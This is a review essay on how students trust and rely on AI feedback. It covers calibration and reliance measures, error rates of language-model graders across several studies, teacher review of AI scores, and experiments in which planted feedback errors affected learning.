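# Trust in AI feedback on student work: over-reliance, lost confidence and the effect of explanations

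## What it means to trust AI feedback, and how it is measured

AI feedback on student work is any comment, hint or mark that a computer system gives a learner on something they have written, coded or solved. Much of it now comes from large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Students get it through software their school provides or by pasting a draft into a chatbot. Teachers call feedback formative when it is meant to help the learner improve, as opposed to a final mark. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) cites a UK survey in which 94% of undergraduates used generative AI to support assessed work.

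Some AI feedback is wrong, and the errors are hard for students to notice because they tend to ask for help where they know least. Researchers study how much students trust the feedback and whether they can tell good comments from bad ones. More trust does not by itself improve this ability.

Suppose a student writes a paragraph arguing that a city should make its buses free, using one town's trial as evidence, and a chatbot comments, "This claim needs a source." The student can add a source, or dismiss the comment after seeing that the paragraph already names one. They can also follow the comment in part by moving the source nearer to the claim, check the marking criteria, ask a teacher, or ask the chatbot which claim it means. Chen and Lou (2026), in *Navigating AI feedback in translation training*, recorded choices of this kind from 78 translation students, who accepted 68.2% of the suggestions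 that ChatGPT-3.5, now an old model, made on their translations. After rejecting a suggestion, students often revised the sentence themselves, looked things up or discussed the issue with the chatbot.

### Trust, reliance and self-confidence

The vocabulary for describing trust in AI feedback comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that work in *Trust in automation* and defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For a student, trust is the belief that the AI's feedback is good enough to act on. Reliance is what the student does with the feedback, such as accepting, checking or rejecting a comment. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance, because workload,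 lack of time and the effort of using the machine also affect what a person does.

Some students rely on AI even though they trust it less than a human. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), Pal, Duddu and colleagues interviewed eight computer science graduate students as they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but consulted them less, for fear of looking incompetent. One called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews cannot establish how common this is, and the students' reliance on AI was self-reported. But behavioural data also show a loose link between trust and reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often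 they followed the AI's advice, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

Self-confidence is the learner's belief in their own answer or ability. Researchers measure it separately from trust in the AI because a student can think well of the chatbot and badly of their own essay, or well of both. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measured both on seven-point scales. They used statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" for trust, and for self-confidence they asked people how sure they felt of each decision before and after the advice. Self-confidence directly affects reliance. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), people accepted AI recommendations less often when they felt sure of their own answer. But in one experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence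 Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who relied more on the advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves, so a student who feels surer after using a chatbot has not necessarily become more independent of it.

Students' confidence in themselves and their trust in AI can be related in opposite ways to how well they judge its suggestions. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025), 50 undergraduates worked on 14 Python problems with a chatbot whose first suggestion was right on eight and deliberately wrong on six. Students with more confidence in their own programming were better at accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones (a correlation of 0.33). Students who trusted the chatbot more at the end had been worse at this (−0.30) and had accepted more of the wrong suggestions (0.44). This was a small pilot,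 and the students rated that trust after the task, so accepting suggestions may have led them to trust the chatbot rather than the reverse. General trust in AI, which the students rated beforehand, had no significant correlation with accepting wrong suggestions.

Trust is calibrated when how far a learner trusts or relies on feedback matches how often that feedback is right, so neither high nor low trust is good in itself. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the machine can do and distrust when it falls short. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, apply much the same scheme to schools and propose that teachers make calibration an explicit goal. Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how precisely a person's trust follows differences in the machine's capability. A student who accepts three-quarters of the comments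 from a system that is right three-quarters of the time is well matched on average, but may have poor resolution because they may be accepting comments at random. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers mostly test whether trust is calibrated by counting how often people follow the advice. A result about "trust" may therefore be one about reliance.

To calibrate their trust, students also need to find out whether the advice was right, and they seldom do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only when told whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier trial was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A student who revises an essay on a chatbot's advice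 may never learn whether a particular comment was sound.

### Over-reliance, dependence and the purpose of a learning task

Papers use "over-reliance" for two different problems. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use it for single misjudgements, such as adopting a wrong output. They reserve "overdependence" for a lasting pattern in which a person substitutes the machine for their own judgement and learning. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on the loss of skills through AI, uses "over-reliance" for something close to that lasting pattern, in which people hand over tasks at the expense of their own capabilities.

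Over-reliance is accepting AI feedback that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI feedback that is right. Dependence is being unable or unwilling to do a task without AI help that one should have learned to do alone. A student who writes well unaided may accept a bad correction when tired, which is over-reliance without dependence. Another may accept hundreds of corrections, all of them good, and be unable to find any faults in a new draft without help, which is dependence without over-reliance.

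An employer would have little reason to object to a student who accepts only good corrections, since the resulting documents are clean, but a teacher would, because a course essay is practice for the next one. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in the title of their paper, *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*. A better text is a performance gain, and it counts as learning only if the student has become better at writing one.

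Most experiments on AI advice measure task performance, which is what an employer would care about. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. In these studies, success meant that the pair beat whichever did better alone. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice, and only 10 studies included conditions in which people found out the right answers. These experiments provide good tools for measuring reliance, but most gave participants little chance to learn. In a course, judging the feedback is part of what students have to learn, and *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) calls calibrated reliance a learning outcome in its own right.

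### Counting good and bad decisions

Suppose an AI makes 20 comments on an essay, each pointing to a fault. The fault is real in 15 cases, and the other 5 comments are wrong. Student A accepts all 20 comments, while Student B accepts 9 of the right ones and 1 of the wrong ones. Accepting a right comment and rejecting a wrong one both count as correct decisions, so A makes 15 correct decisions and B makes 13 (9 acceptances and 4 rejections).

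A is ahead by that count, but only because the system was right most of the time. A accepted every comment, right or wrong, and could have done so without reading them. B accepted 60% of the right comments and 20% of the wrong ones, so only B was telling good from bad. If 5 comments had been right and 15 wrong, A would have made 5 correct decisions by accepting them all, and B would have made 15 at the same acceptance rates as before.

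Acceptance rates still leave something out. A student may accept a right comment merely because they had already seen the fault, in which case the comment changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer alone first, then see the advice, then keep or revise their answer. Only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ enter the count, and they yield two ratios:

**Relative AI reliance** = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

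**Relative self-reliance** = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and a person who sorted the advice perfectly would score 1 on both. Suppose A and B had each judged the essay's 20 passages before seeing any comments. Each found 5 of the 15 real faults and missed 10, and each recognised 4 of the 5 sound passages but wrongly marked the other as faulty. Of the 9 correct comments that B accepted, 5 pointed out faults B had already found and 4 changed B's mind. B had missed 10 faults, so B's relative AI reliance is 4 out of 10. The one wrong comment that B accepted repeated B's own mistake. On the other 4 sound passages, B kept the correct judgement despite the wrong comments.

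The table sets these ratios beside simpler measures, including the agreement fraction and switch fraction that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports with them.

| Measure | What it counts | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct decisions, out of 20 | 75% | 65% |
| Agreement fraction | comments accepted, out of 20 | 100% | 50% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's view, out of 14 initial disagreements | 100% | 29% |
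| Over-reliance | wrong comments accepted, out of 5 | 100% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | right comments rejected, out of 15 | 0% | 40% |
| Relative AI reliance | rightful switches, out of 10 | 100% | 40% |
| Relative self-reliance | rightful refusals, out of 4 | 0% | 100% |

B lost a good deal of help by rejecting 6 sound comments out of 15. But accuracy, agreement and switching all favour A, and none of them shows that A failed to tell sound comments from unsound ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 16 used accuracy as a measure, 10 used relative AI reliance and 9 used relative self-reliance. The choice of measure also affects conclusions about remedies. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points, but there was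 no evidence that people had got better at telling right advice from wrong.

People can keep their own answers even when AI advice is right. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was set to be right on half of the reviews. Participants who got the advice without explanations switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right. They kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) related both rates to trust in an experiment with dermatologists. Those who trusted the system more switched more often when its advice was right, but held firm less often when it was wrong.

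Measuring reliance this way requires someone to decide which comments are right, which is easy with planted programming errors and hard with essays. Hossain and Nawmi argue that academic writing offers no signal of correctness against which to score reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a person may take only one phrase of an AI's text, and suggest measuring how much a draft changes and where. The objection is stronger for text that a student and an AI write together than for separate comments. A comment such as "This claim needs a source" is false if the source is there. But two teachers may disagree about whether a sentence is too casual, and then a researcher can at best record what experienced markers would accept.

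### What questionnaires, logs and later tests can show

Questionnaires can measure attitudes, and they are the usual way to measure self-confidence. In *Medical students’ perceptions of AI-based feedback and feedforward on communication skills* (2025), students rated the trustworthiness of AI feedback on their consultations at a median of 4 on a six-point scale. Knowing whether 4 was too high or too low would require a separate check of the feedback. *Trust, ethical, and learning impact of artificial intelligence feedback in English education* (2026) has the same limitation. It found a strong association between trust in AI feedback and engagement with it, but learners reported both, and high engagement with bad advice would have counted as a success. Questionnaires about behaviour give a weak indication of what students do. In the Python experiment, students' own estimates of their over-reliance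 correlated at 0.36 with their actual acceptance of wrong suggestions.

An acceptance log records reliance itself. Chen and Lou's translation students had an acceptance rate of 68.2%, which could result from either careful or careless reading. With an expert's verdict on each suggestion, researchers can also calculate rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, and adding the student's first answer lets them calculate Schemmer's two ratios. Chen and Lou also had students write down a reason for every decision as they made it, which shows whether a student rejected a suggestion as an error or to protect their own style. Clicks alone can't show this difference.

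Only a later test without AI can provide evidence of dependence, including whether correct help can weaken unaided skill. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who were free to use AI did better in the first session, but the share of their text that a detector flagged as AI-generated also rose by 22 percentage points, so the gain could have come from learning, machine-written prose or both. A smaller gain remained after the researchers took the tool away. Hossain and Nawmi describe a randomised experiment by Fan and colleagues in which AI-assisted writers improved their essays more than the comparison groups but showed no advantage in knowledge or transfer. Students may themselves sense a difference between assisted and unaided performance. In the survey behind *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*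 (2026), 75% reported that AI had improved their assignment grades and 61% that it had improved their exam grades. A later test cannot show which comments helped and which did harm without a log of the feedback session.

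## How AI feedback comes to be wrong, vague or off-target

A language model writes its comment from a prompt, which is all the information it has about the work. University-provided software usually builds the prompt from the task, a model answer or rubric (a list of marking criteria), the student's text and instructions about the kind of feedback to give. The model returns a comment and often a mark, and in some courses a person checks both before the student sees them. A student who uses a chatbot instead may paste in only the draft.

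AI feedback can be false, too vague to act on, or inconsistent with what the course teaches. It can also give the wrong mark or misinterpret what the student meant. Many of these failures start before the model generates any text.

### Where the process breaks down

Some marking errors come from the lecturer's model answer. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) examined the comments that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave 70 students on a mock statistics exam in Munich in January 2024. One question asked what a figure of 0.3021 meant for the link between household income and holiday spending. Ten students correctly answered that each extra euro of income went with 0.3021 euros more spending, but GPT-4 marked them wrong on the grounds that the figure should be 30 cents. The model answer had "30 cents", though neither the task nor the solution specified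 the unit. Marking a right answer as wrong is called a false negative, and the opposite error is a false positive.

GPT-4 also misread what students were doing. Some questions supplied an intermediate value for anyone who had failed to solve the previous step. In several comments, GPT-4 overlooked that the student might have used this value and treated the answer as a mistake. Handwriting adds more literal misreadings. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 grade handwritten exams from a computer graphics course. The model repeatedly struggled to tell which option a student had chosen after correcting a multiple-choice answer, focused on the wrong part of a hand-drawn diagram, and gave credit for keywords without the understanding behind them.

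A rubric can fail by leaving out what everyone on the course already knows. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) built FeedbackWriter, a system that drafts comments on economics essays for teaching assistants to review. One rubric item asked for "a thorough welfare analysis". The teaching assistants knew that this meant covering every kind of gain and loss taught in class, but a model without the course notes might accept an essay that covered only one. Lu and colleagues worked with the instructors to spell out what such items required.

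Feedback can clash with a course even when its content is correct. The Munich lecturers taught two valid ways to calculate chi-squared, a measure of association between two variables, and recommended the shorter one. In 14 comments, GPT-4 displayed the shorter formula but explained the longer one.

AI feedback can also repeat the wording of its prompt. In *Stretching AI's reach*, Lo, Wong and colleagues studied a Hong Kong university's system that used GPT-4 Turbo to comment on drafts of 1,500-word reports. The prompt included a description of top-level work for each of nine rubric items and an instruction to support each comment with examples from the draft. The comments often reused the rubric's phrases. The model praised one student for "well-integrated evidence" in each body paragraph, although two paragraphs contained no evidence. Lo and colleagues suspect that the model used the rubric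 as a template, and because the rubric described only excellent work, the copied phrases were praise.

Other comments from the same system were true but of little use. One student received the comment that "greater variety in sentence structure could further improve readability", which could apply to almost any report. Lo and colleagues counted that comment as accurate, so an accuracy rate alone can make vague feedback look good.

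### How often feedback fails

Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, compared comments from three low-cost models with a teacher's comments on the same answers. The table lists their result alongside error rates from the other studies.

| Study | Model and date | Work assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4, January 2024 | 2,389 comments on statistics answers | 7% contained an error |
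| Lo and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, published 2025 | 333 comments on 37 reports | 14% inaccurate, 59% without an example from the text |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o, essays from early 2025 | 2,100 rubric judgements on 60 economics essays | 15% differed from an expert's |
| Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2025–26 | Comments on 3,041 computing answers | 5–7% pointed out a misconception, against 15% for the teacher |
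| AlGhamdi | Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026 | Comments on 20 handwritten exam papers | 7% inaccurate where students lost marks, 2% where they got full marks |

The tasks and the definitions of an error differ too much for the table to show a trend. Error rates also varied widely within each study. In Munich, two of the 38 questions produced 64 of the 167 faulty comments, and 13 questions produced none. On one of the two, GPT-4 took its figures from an earlier table instead of the new one. On the other, it treated a yes-or-no variable, whether a household had children, as the number of children. Most of the errors were in comments on wrong answers. About 11% of those comments were faulty, against 3% of comments on right answers, so the students who most needed an explanation were the most likely to get a bad one.

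Herklotz and colleagues separate errors that students can easily spot from explanations that are plausible but wrong. The easily spotted errors include the 30-cent dispute, a garbled German word and a comment that brought birds and fishes into a question about owning dogs or cats. Such errors waste time and annoy people, and they may still mislead a student who was already unsure. The plausible errors include eight comments that confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories have none. A student just learning these terms has little reason to doubt a fluent explanation of them. Herklotz and colleagues expect plausible errors to do more lasting harm, but they sorted the errors by their own judgement and did not test which ones students noticed.

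In Hong Kong, most of the errors concerned one part of the rubric, referencing. The system gave each report one comment on referencing, and 29 of these 37 comments were wrong, compared with 17 of the other 296. Typically it reported that citations were consistent when they were not, or that the report had a reference list when it had none. A student could check such a claim in a minute, but has no obvious reason to do so after being told that the references are fine.

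Students can check a comment more easily when it includes an example from their draft, because they can see whether the quoted passage supports it. Of the comments with an example, 7% were inaccurate, compared with 19% of those without. Much of that difference may come from comments on referencing, which rarely had examples. Of the accurate comments with an example, 69% illustrated only a strength, so students saw more precisely what they had done well than what they needed to change.

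Failing to point out a student's misconception can matter as much as making an error. In the data that Zhao and colleagues used, the teacher identified a misconception in 31.5% of comments on the weakest answers (0 to 2 points out of 10), while the models did so in only 5–7%. The models included praise in about half of their comments on these answers and suggestions for improvement in 60–77%. They mostly listed missing content, which does little to help a student who has misunderstood the idea. Zhao and colleagues identified comments about misconceptions by searching for words such as "incorrect", so they would have missed gentler corrections, and the real gap may be smaller.

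The models also gave separate scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology, but these scores rose and fell almost together, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. A student with a low reasoning score therefore could not conclude that reasoning was the particular problem.

### What better models fix and what they leave

Better models seem to help most with reading students' work. Claude Opus 4.6 graded handwritten work in a mix of Arabic and English, and its total marks correlated at 0.97 with those of the course's teacher, AlGhamdi, although it was still weak on drawings. AlGhamdi was the only human marker, so the result shows agreement with one person's standard.

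Newer models were only slightly better at judging whether essays in the economics course met the criteria. Lu and colleagues ran three models on the essays that their expert had marked. GPT-4o matched the expert on 84.6% of judgements, compared with 85.8% for the newer GPT-5 and 85.7% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Clearer criteria can make a larger difference than that. AlGhamdi describes an experiment by Yiğiter and Boduroğlu in which GPT-4o scored handwritten Turkish answers. Its scores agreed closely with human scores when it had standard criteria, and poorly when it had none. In the FeedbackWriter records, assistants reversed an average of 4.7 AI judgements per first draft on one assignment and 0.7 on the next, which had a clearer rubric. The rubric may not explain the whole drop, because the task also changed and a different group of assistants used the AI suggestions on the second assignment.

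The remedy for the wrong-table error in Munich depends on where the failure started. A stronger model should be able to use the new table if it was in the prompt, but no model could use it if the software left it out. Similarly, the system can take account of a lecturer's preferred formula, or a term that a class uses in a narrow sense, only if somebody puts that information in the prompt.

But AI can misjudge an essay even when it has the marking criteria. ai@cam's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a Cambridge-led project, found that AI marks fell in the same degree band as human marks only 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university. The project tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 undergraduate essays, according to 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, a Chinese newspaper's account of the work. Even with full marking criteria and the expected spread of marks, the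 models marked down essays that human markers had rated first-class and marked up weak ones. They also favoured longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. When the researchers submitted the same essay again, the mark barely changed, so a student who gets the same mark twice can't take that as evidence that it is right.

Matching a degree band is a demanding test, because a one-mark difference at a boundary counts as a miss and human markers disagree too. But comparing average marks can be too forgiving. In a Cardiff University study described in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, overall AI marks were fairly close to human marks on average, but marks for individual criteria differed considerably. These criteria matter most to a student revising a draft, because they indicate what to work on.

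### Human review as a filter

A teacher or assistant who reads the AI's comments before students do can supply some of the missing context. Lu and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants at the University of Michigan in early 2025. For one of two essay assignments, each assistant saw GPT-4o's suggestions and could adopt, edit or dismiss them. For the other, the assistant worked from the same rubric without AI.

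The assistants reversed 11.3% of the AI's judgements on whether an essay met a rubric item. They also made vague comments more specific. For example, one student wrote "substitutes" where the course required "substitutes in consumption". The AI's question was too general to reveal what was missing, so an assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?"

Students who received the AI-assisted comments improved their essays more. Their average scores rose from 47% to 69%, while those of students whose assistants worked alone rose from 50% to 67%. After adjusting for other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated the advantage at half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. But GPT-4o scored both drafts, using the same rubric-based process that had produced the suggestions. A later test, marked by people who didn't know which feedback each student had received, showed no significant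 difference in learning. Assistants with AI suggestions also wrote more comments, about 10.5 per first draft instead of 6.6 on the first assignment, so students may have improved their essays partly because they had more comments to work with.

The trial compared assistants with and without AI, but no students received the AI's comments directly, so it cannot show how much harm the human check prevented. The 88.7% figure measures how often the assistants agreed with GPT-4o, not how often it was right, since an assistant can agree with a wrong judgement. The expert who marked a sample of 60 essays agreed with GPT-4o less often, on 84.6% of judgements. The assistants may have missed some errors, or they and the expert may have read the rubric differently.

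Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers catch wrong scores by planting some. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with five answers, each already labelled right or wrong, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. For some teachers the fair score was 8, so the proposal was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the proposal was too generous. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed score to a colleague or an AI system, then asked the teachers what score they would give.

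Goulas and colleagues found that when a proposed score was too harsh, teachers' final scores were on average 1.4 points from the fair score if they thought the harsh score came from a colleague, and 1.6 points away if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the remaining error was 22% larger when they thought the score came from an AI. When the proposed score was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

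Under either label, harsh scores were still off by an average of about half of the original three points, and generous scores by more than half. The teachers could have worked out the fair score by counting the correct answers. Real marking seldom allows such a simple check, so errors are harder to find, although teachers may take more care when a real student's grade is at stake.

The assistants in the FeedbackWriter study liked GPT-4o's tendency to be too strict, because they found it easier to dismiss an unfounded criticism than to notice a fault the AI had missed. Yet harsh scores were the ones the Greek teachers corrected less fully when they believed an AI had produced them. The two groups' working methods may explain the difference. The assistants reported judging each rubric item themselves before consulting the AI, the software highlighted the sentences behind each AI judgement,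 and the comment box stayed empty until they filled it. The Greek teachers saw a finished score before giving their own. Neither experiment varied these features, so their effect is untested.

Careful review also takes time. The Michigan assistants spent about as long on each essay with AI as without it. Sending people only the doubtful cases could reduce the work. AlGhamdi describes a calculus exam on which Kortemeyer and colleagues tried this with GPT-5. Under cautious settings, the AI's marks accounted for 95% of the variation in human marks, up from 85%, but people had to mark about 70% of the items themselves.

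## What happens when students do not notice that feedback is wrong

When a teacher misses an error in feedback, or does not read the feedback at all, only the student can catch it. Researchers have studied the effects of such errors by planting them in computer feedback and measuring how learners did. Errors harmed learners in studies of a programming grader and a statistics chatbot. In a third study, on maths problems, learners improved even when every comment they received contained an error.

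### Wrong answers marked as right

*Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how an unnoticed error does harm, although it concerns a grader much simpler than a language model. The study took place in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois in autumn 2021. Students read a short piece of Python code and described in plain English what it did. The grader judged each description by the words and word pairs in it and marked it right or wrong, with no partial credit. It was about 87% accurate, roughly the same as the course's teaching assistants. Students also saw model answers and a labelled diagram of the code, whatever their mark.

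Suppose the code counts how many numbers in a list are greater than 10, and a student writes that it adds those numbers up. If the grader marks this answer correct, the mark is a false positive. The model answer underneath contains the word "counts", but a student who has just been marked correct may not read it. The student then writes "adds up" again on a later question about code that counts the numbers less than 10.

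Li, Hsu and colleagues ran a quasi-experiment, observing what students did and using statistics to adjust for differences between them, because an ordinary experiment on false positives would have to make randomly chosen students write wrong answers. The software marked two questions right and two wrong whatever the student wrote, and the normal grader marked the others. Students learned of this only at the end. The researchers then marked every answer themselves to find which marks were wrong. By their marking, 38% of the marks in one part of the study and 33% in the other were wrong, a far higher error rate than in the course.

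After the first set of questions, students answered a second set without feedback, for a bonus of 25 cents per correct answer. Each new question was a slight variation on an earlier one, such as the same code with "less than" in place of "greater than". The analysis covers 29 students who answered both sets in a video interview and 36 who answered them alone in an online survey. Interviewers asked students whether they thought each answer was right and how they had used the feedback. Survey students could move on or press a button to report that the grader might have made a mistake.

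To estimate the harm of false positives, Li, Hsu and colleagues compared wrong answers marked right with wrong answers marked wrong. Their model adjusted for the question, its place in the order, the student, and the student's expected grade and confidence. In the interviews, the modelled chance of a correct later answer was 40.3% after a correct mark and 28.8% after a false positive. In the survey, it was 37.2% after a correct mark and 16.3% after a false positive.

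Part of the reason is that students spent less time on the feedback. Students in the survey spent an average of 4.8 seconds on it when the grader correctly marked them wrong, and 1.4 seconds less when it wrongly marked them right. Many students said they usually skipped the feedback on their homework once they saw that an answer was marked right. One interviewee discovered a mistake only by reading the model answers, and said they would otherwise have thought, "Okay, sweet, I'm right."

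Students often missed their mistakes even when they read the feedback. Among students who spent the same time on it, those whose wrong answer was marked right were much less likely to see that it was wrong than those whose wrong answer was marked wrong. Some interviewees read the model answers and called their own answer "similar", though it described a different operation. Others had written something too ambiguous for full credit and argued that the meaning was the same. Overall, interviewees recognised a wrong answer 73% of the time when the grader marked it wrong and 37% of the time when the grader marked it right. For survey students, the figures were 75% and 20%.

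Students who didn't see their mistake mostly repeated it. When a student got the later question wrong after a false positive, the new answer contained the same mistake or further ones in 60% of cases, and in another 26% it was better but still incomplete. Students who recognised the mistake had about 2.7 times the odds of answering the later question correctly in the interviews, and 3.5 times in the survey. Time spent on the feedback made no separate difference in a model that included whether the student had noticed. Reading for longer therefore seems to have helped only by making students more likely to notice.

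The evidence for this last step is weaker than the evidence that false positives do harm, because the researchers controlled some of the marks but could not control which students noticed an error.

Students who noticed may have understood the code better in ways that their expected grade and stated confidence did not capture.

Students also had little reason to look for false positives, because they thought the grader was more likely to fail a right answer than to pass a wrong one. Before the task, they estimated on average that it passed about 11% of wrong answers and failed between 29% and 37% of right ones.

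### Right answers marked as wrong

False negatives had less consistent effects. Interviewees who had answered correctly had a 67.1% chance of getting the later question right after a correct mark and a 61.7% chance after a false negative, a difference small enough to be random variation. In the survey, the chance was 67.0% after a correct mark and 36.3% after a false negative.

Survey students who received a false negative, where the grader rejected a correct answer, spent more than twice as long on the feedback as students whose correct answers were accepted. But neither the extra time nor realising that the grader was wrong predicted a better answer later. In 23 cases, a student received a false negative and then got the later question wrong. In 22 of these, the later answer still showed a correct understanding of the code. Students had reworded their descriptions to suit the grader and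 made them too vague. One interviewee concluded from the model answers that the phrase "from list x" was unnecessary, and later got a question wrong by not naming the input, which the course required.

Li, Hsu and colleagues suggest that the interviews protected students by making them explain why they thought an answer was right or wrong, but the study did not test this. Students volunteered for the interview or the survey, and the two differed in length and pace, so something else may account for the gap.

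Reducing one kind of marking error usually means accepting more of the other. Li, Hsu and colleagues recommend reducing false positives in coursework meant for practice, because these left students' misunderstandings in place. The course's instructors had chosen to reduce false negatives instead, because students' annoyance at them was easier to see. The survey gives some support to the instructors' choice, since false negatives lowered the survey figures by about 31 percentage points and false positives by about 21. But the survey contained only 19 false negatives, and the interviews showed no clear harm from them. The recommendation to reduce false positives depends on treating a misunderstanding as worse than a badly worded description, which is reasonable in a course on reading code but less obviously so in one on writing.

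Wrong marks may still do harm after the errors stop. Li, Hsu and colleagues cite an experiment by Hirst and DiGennaro Reed in which people who had practised with inaccurate feedback did not start learning immediately when the feedback became accurate.

### False statements from a chatbot

Language models still make both kinds of marking error. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (2026) tested seven of them as tutors in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "if". They handled ideal steps almost perfectly, but too often accepted incorrect solutions and rejected valid ones that were less than ideal. Unlike the Illinois grader, a chatbot also explains things. A false explanation can give a student a new mistake, in addition to any that false positives leave uncorrected.

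To study such explanations, Tiffany Li, who had also co-led the grader study, and her colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic at hand (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*). The participants were 177 college students and adult learners, according to the university's own account (Stevens News, 2025, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?*). They worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot, an online textbook and a search engine as they liked. A button under every response let them report a problem, and they could earn a small bonus for doing so.

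On average, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error the chatbot made. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

The reporting rate probably understates how many errors learners noticed. In the earlier grader survey, 17 of 36 students admitted to not reporting mistakes they had seen. The bonus in the chatbot study should have encouraged reporting, but some learners may still have doubted a response and said nothing. But the gap in accuracy shows that many learners acted on the chatbot's responses, or at least failed to find the right answer elsewhere.

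The accuracy figures describe work that learners did while using the chatbot, and a learner might copy a wrong formula into an exercise but not remember it the next day. But Li, Song and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and self-efficacy, or learners' confidence in their own ability. A learner who trusts a wrong explanation and then fails the exercise may well blame themselves, although the study does not establish that this is why confidence fell.

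Learners could check the chatbot's answers but often saw no need to. Some compared its response with what they already knew and looked further only if the two conflicted. Li cautioned in Stevens News that this "may not work for those with little or incorrect prior knowledge". Others were new to the topic and assumed that the chatbot knew better. Li thinks its fluent, confident manner encouraged this, and learners who trusted the chatbot less did report its errors correctly more often. In a later study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested shorter and less certain answers.

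People with less experience of chatbots and people who were not native English speakers were less likely to report the errors. Practice accuracy fell most among learners who knew less about statistics and among women. Since these are different groups, reporting alone cannot explain how much an error lowered a learner's accuracy. Knowing little statistics could plausibly make an error harder to spot and harder to recover from. The reason for the larger drop among women is unclear.

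### Learners who improved on wrong feedback

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) appears to have found the opposite. The preregistered study randomly assigned 252 learners on an online maths platform to four groups. One group received correct feedback written by a language model, one received feedback with errors in half of the comments, one received feedback with errors in every comment, and one received no feedback. Each learner worked on twelve problems covering three learning objectives. Everyone answered the same test questions before and after, and the learning gain was the difference between the two scores.

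Steinbach and colleagues found that learners improved significantly whether their feedback was always correct or always wrong, and that both groups gained significantly more than learners who received no feedback. They report no such advantage for the group in which half of the comments were wrong.

Learners whose feedback was always wrong spent longer on the problems and were more confused than learners who got no feedback. Learners also rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, so they noticed at least some of the errors. Steinbach and colleagues therefore suggest that learners who saw only wrong feedback noticed the errors, spent more time on the comments and perhaps thought harder about the mathematics.

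The time spent is weak support for that interpretation of the pattern. Illinois survey students also spent much longer on the feedback after a false negative, but they did worse on the later question. Extra time could mean that a learner is working out the correct method or is only confused. To tell which, researchers would need to know what learners did with the time, for example by having them write down which step of a comment they believed and why.

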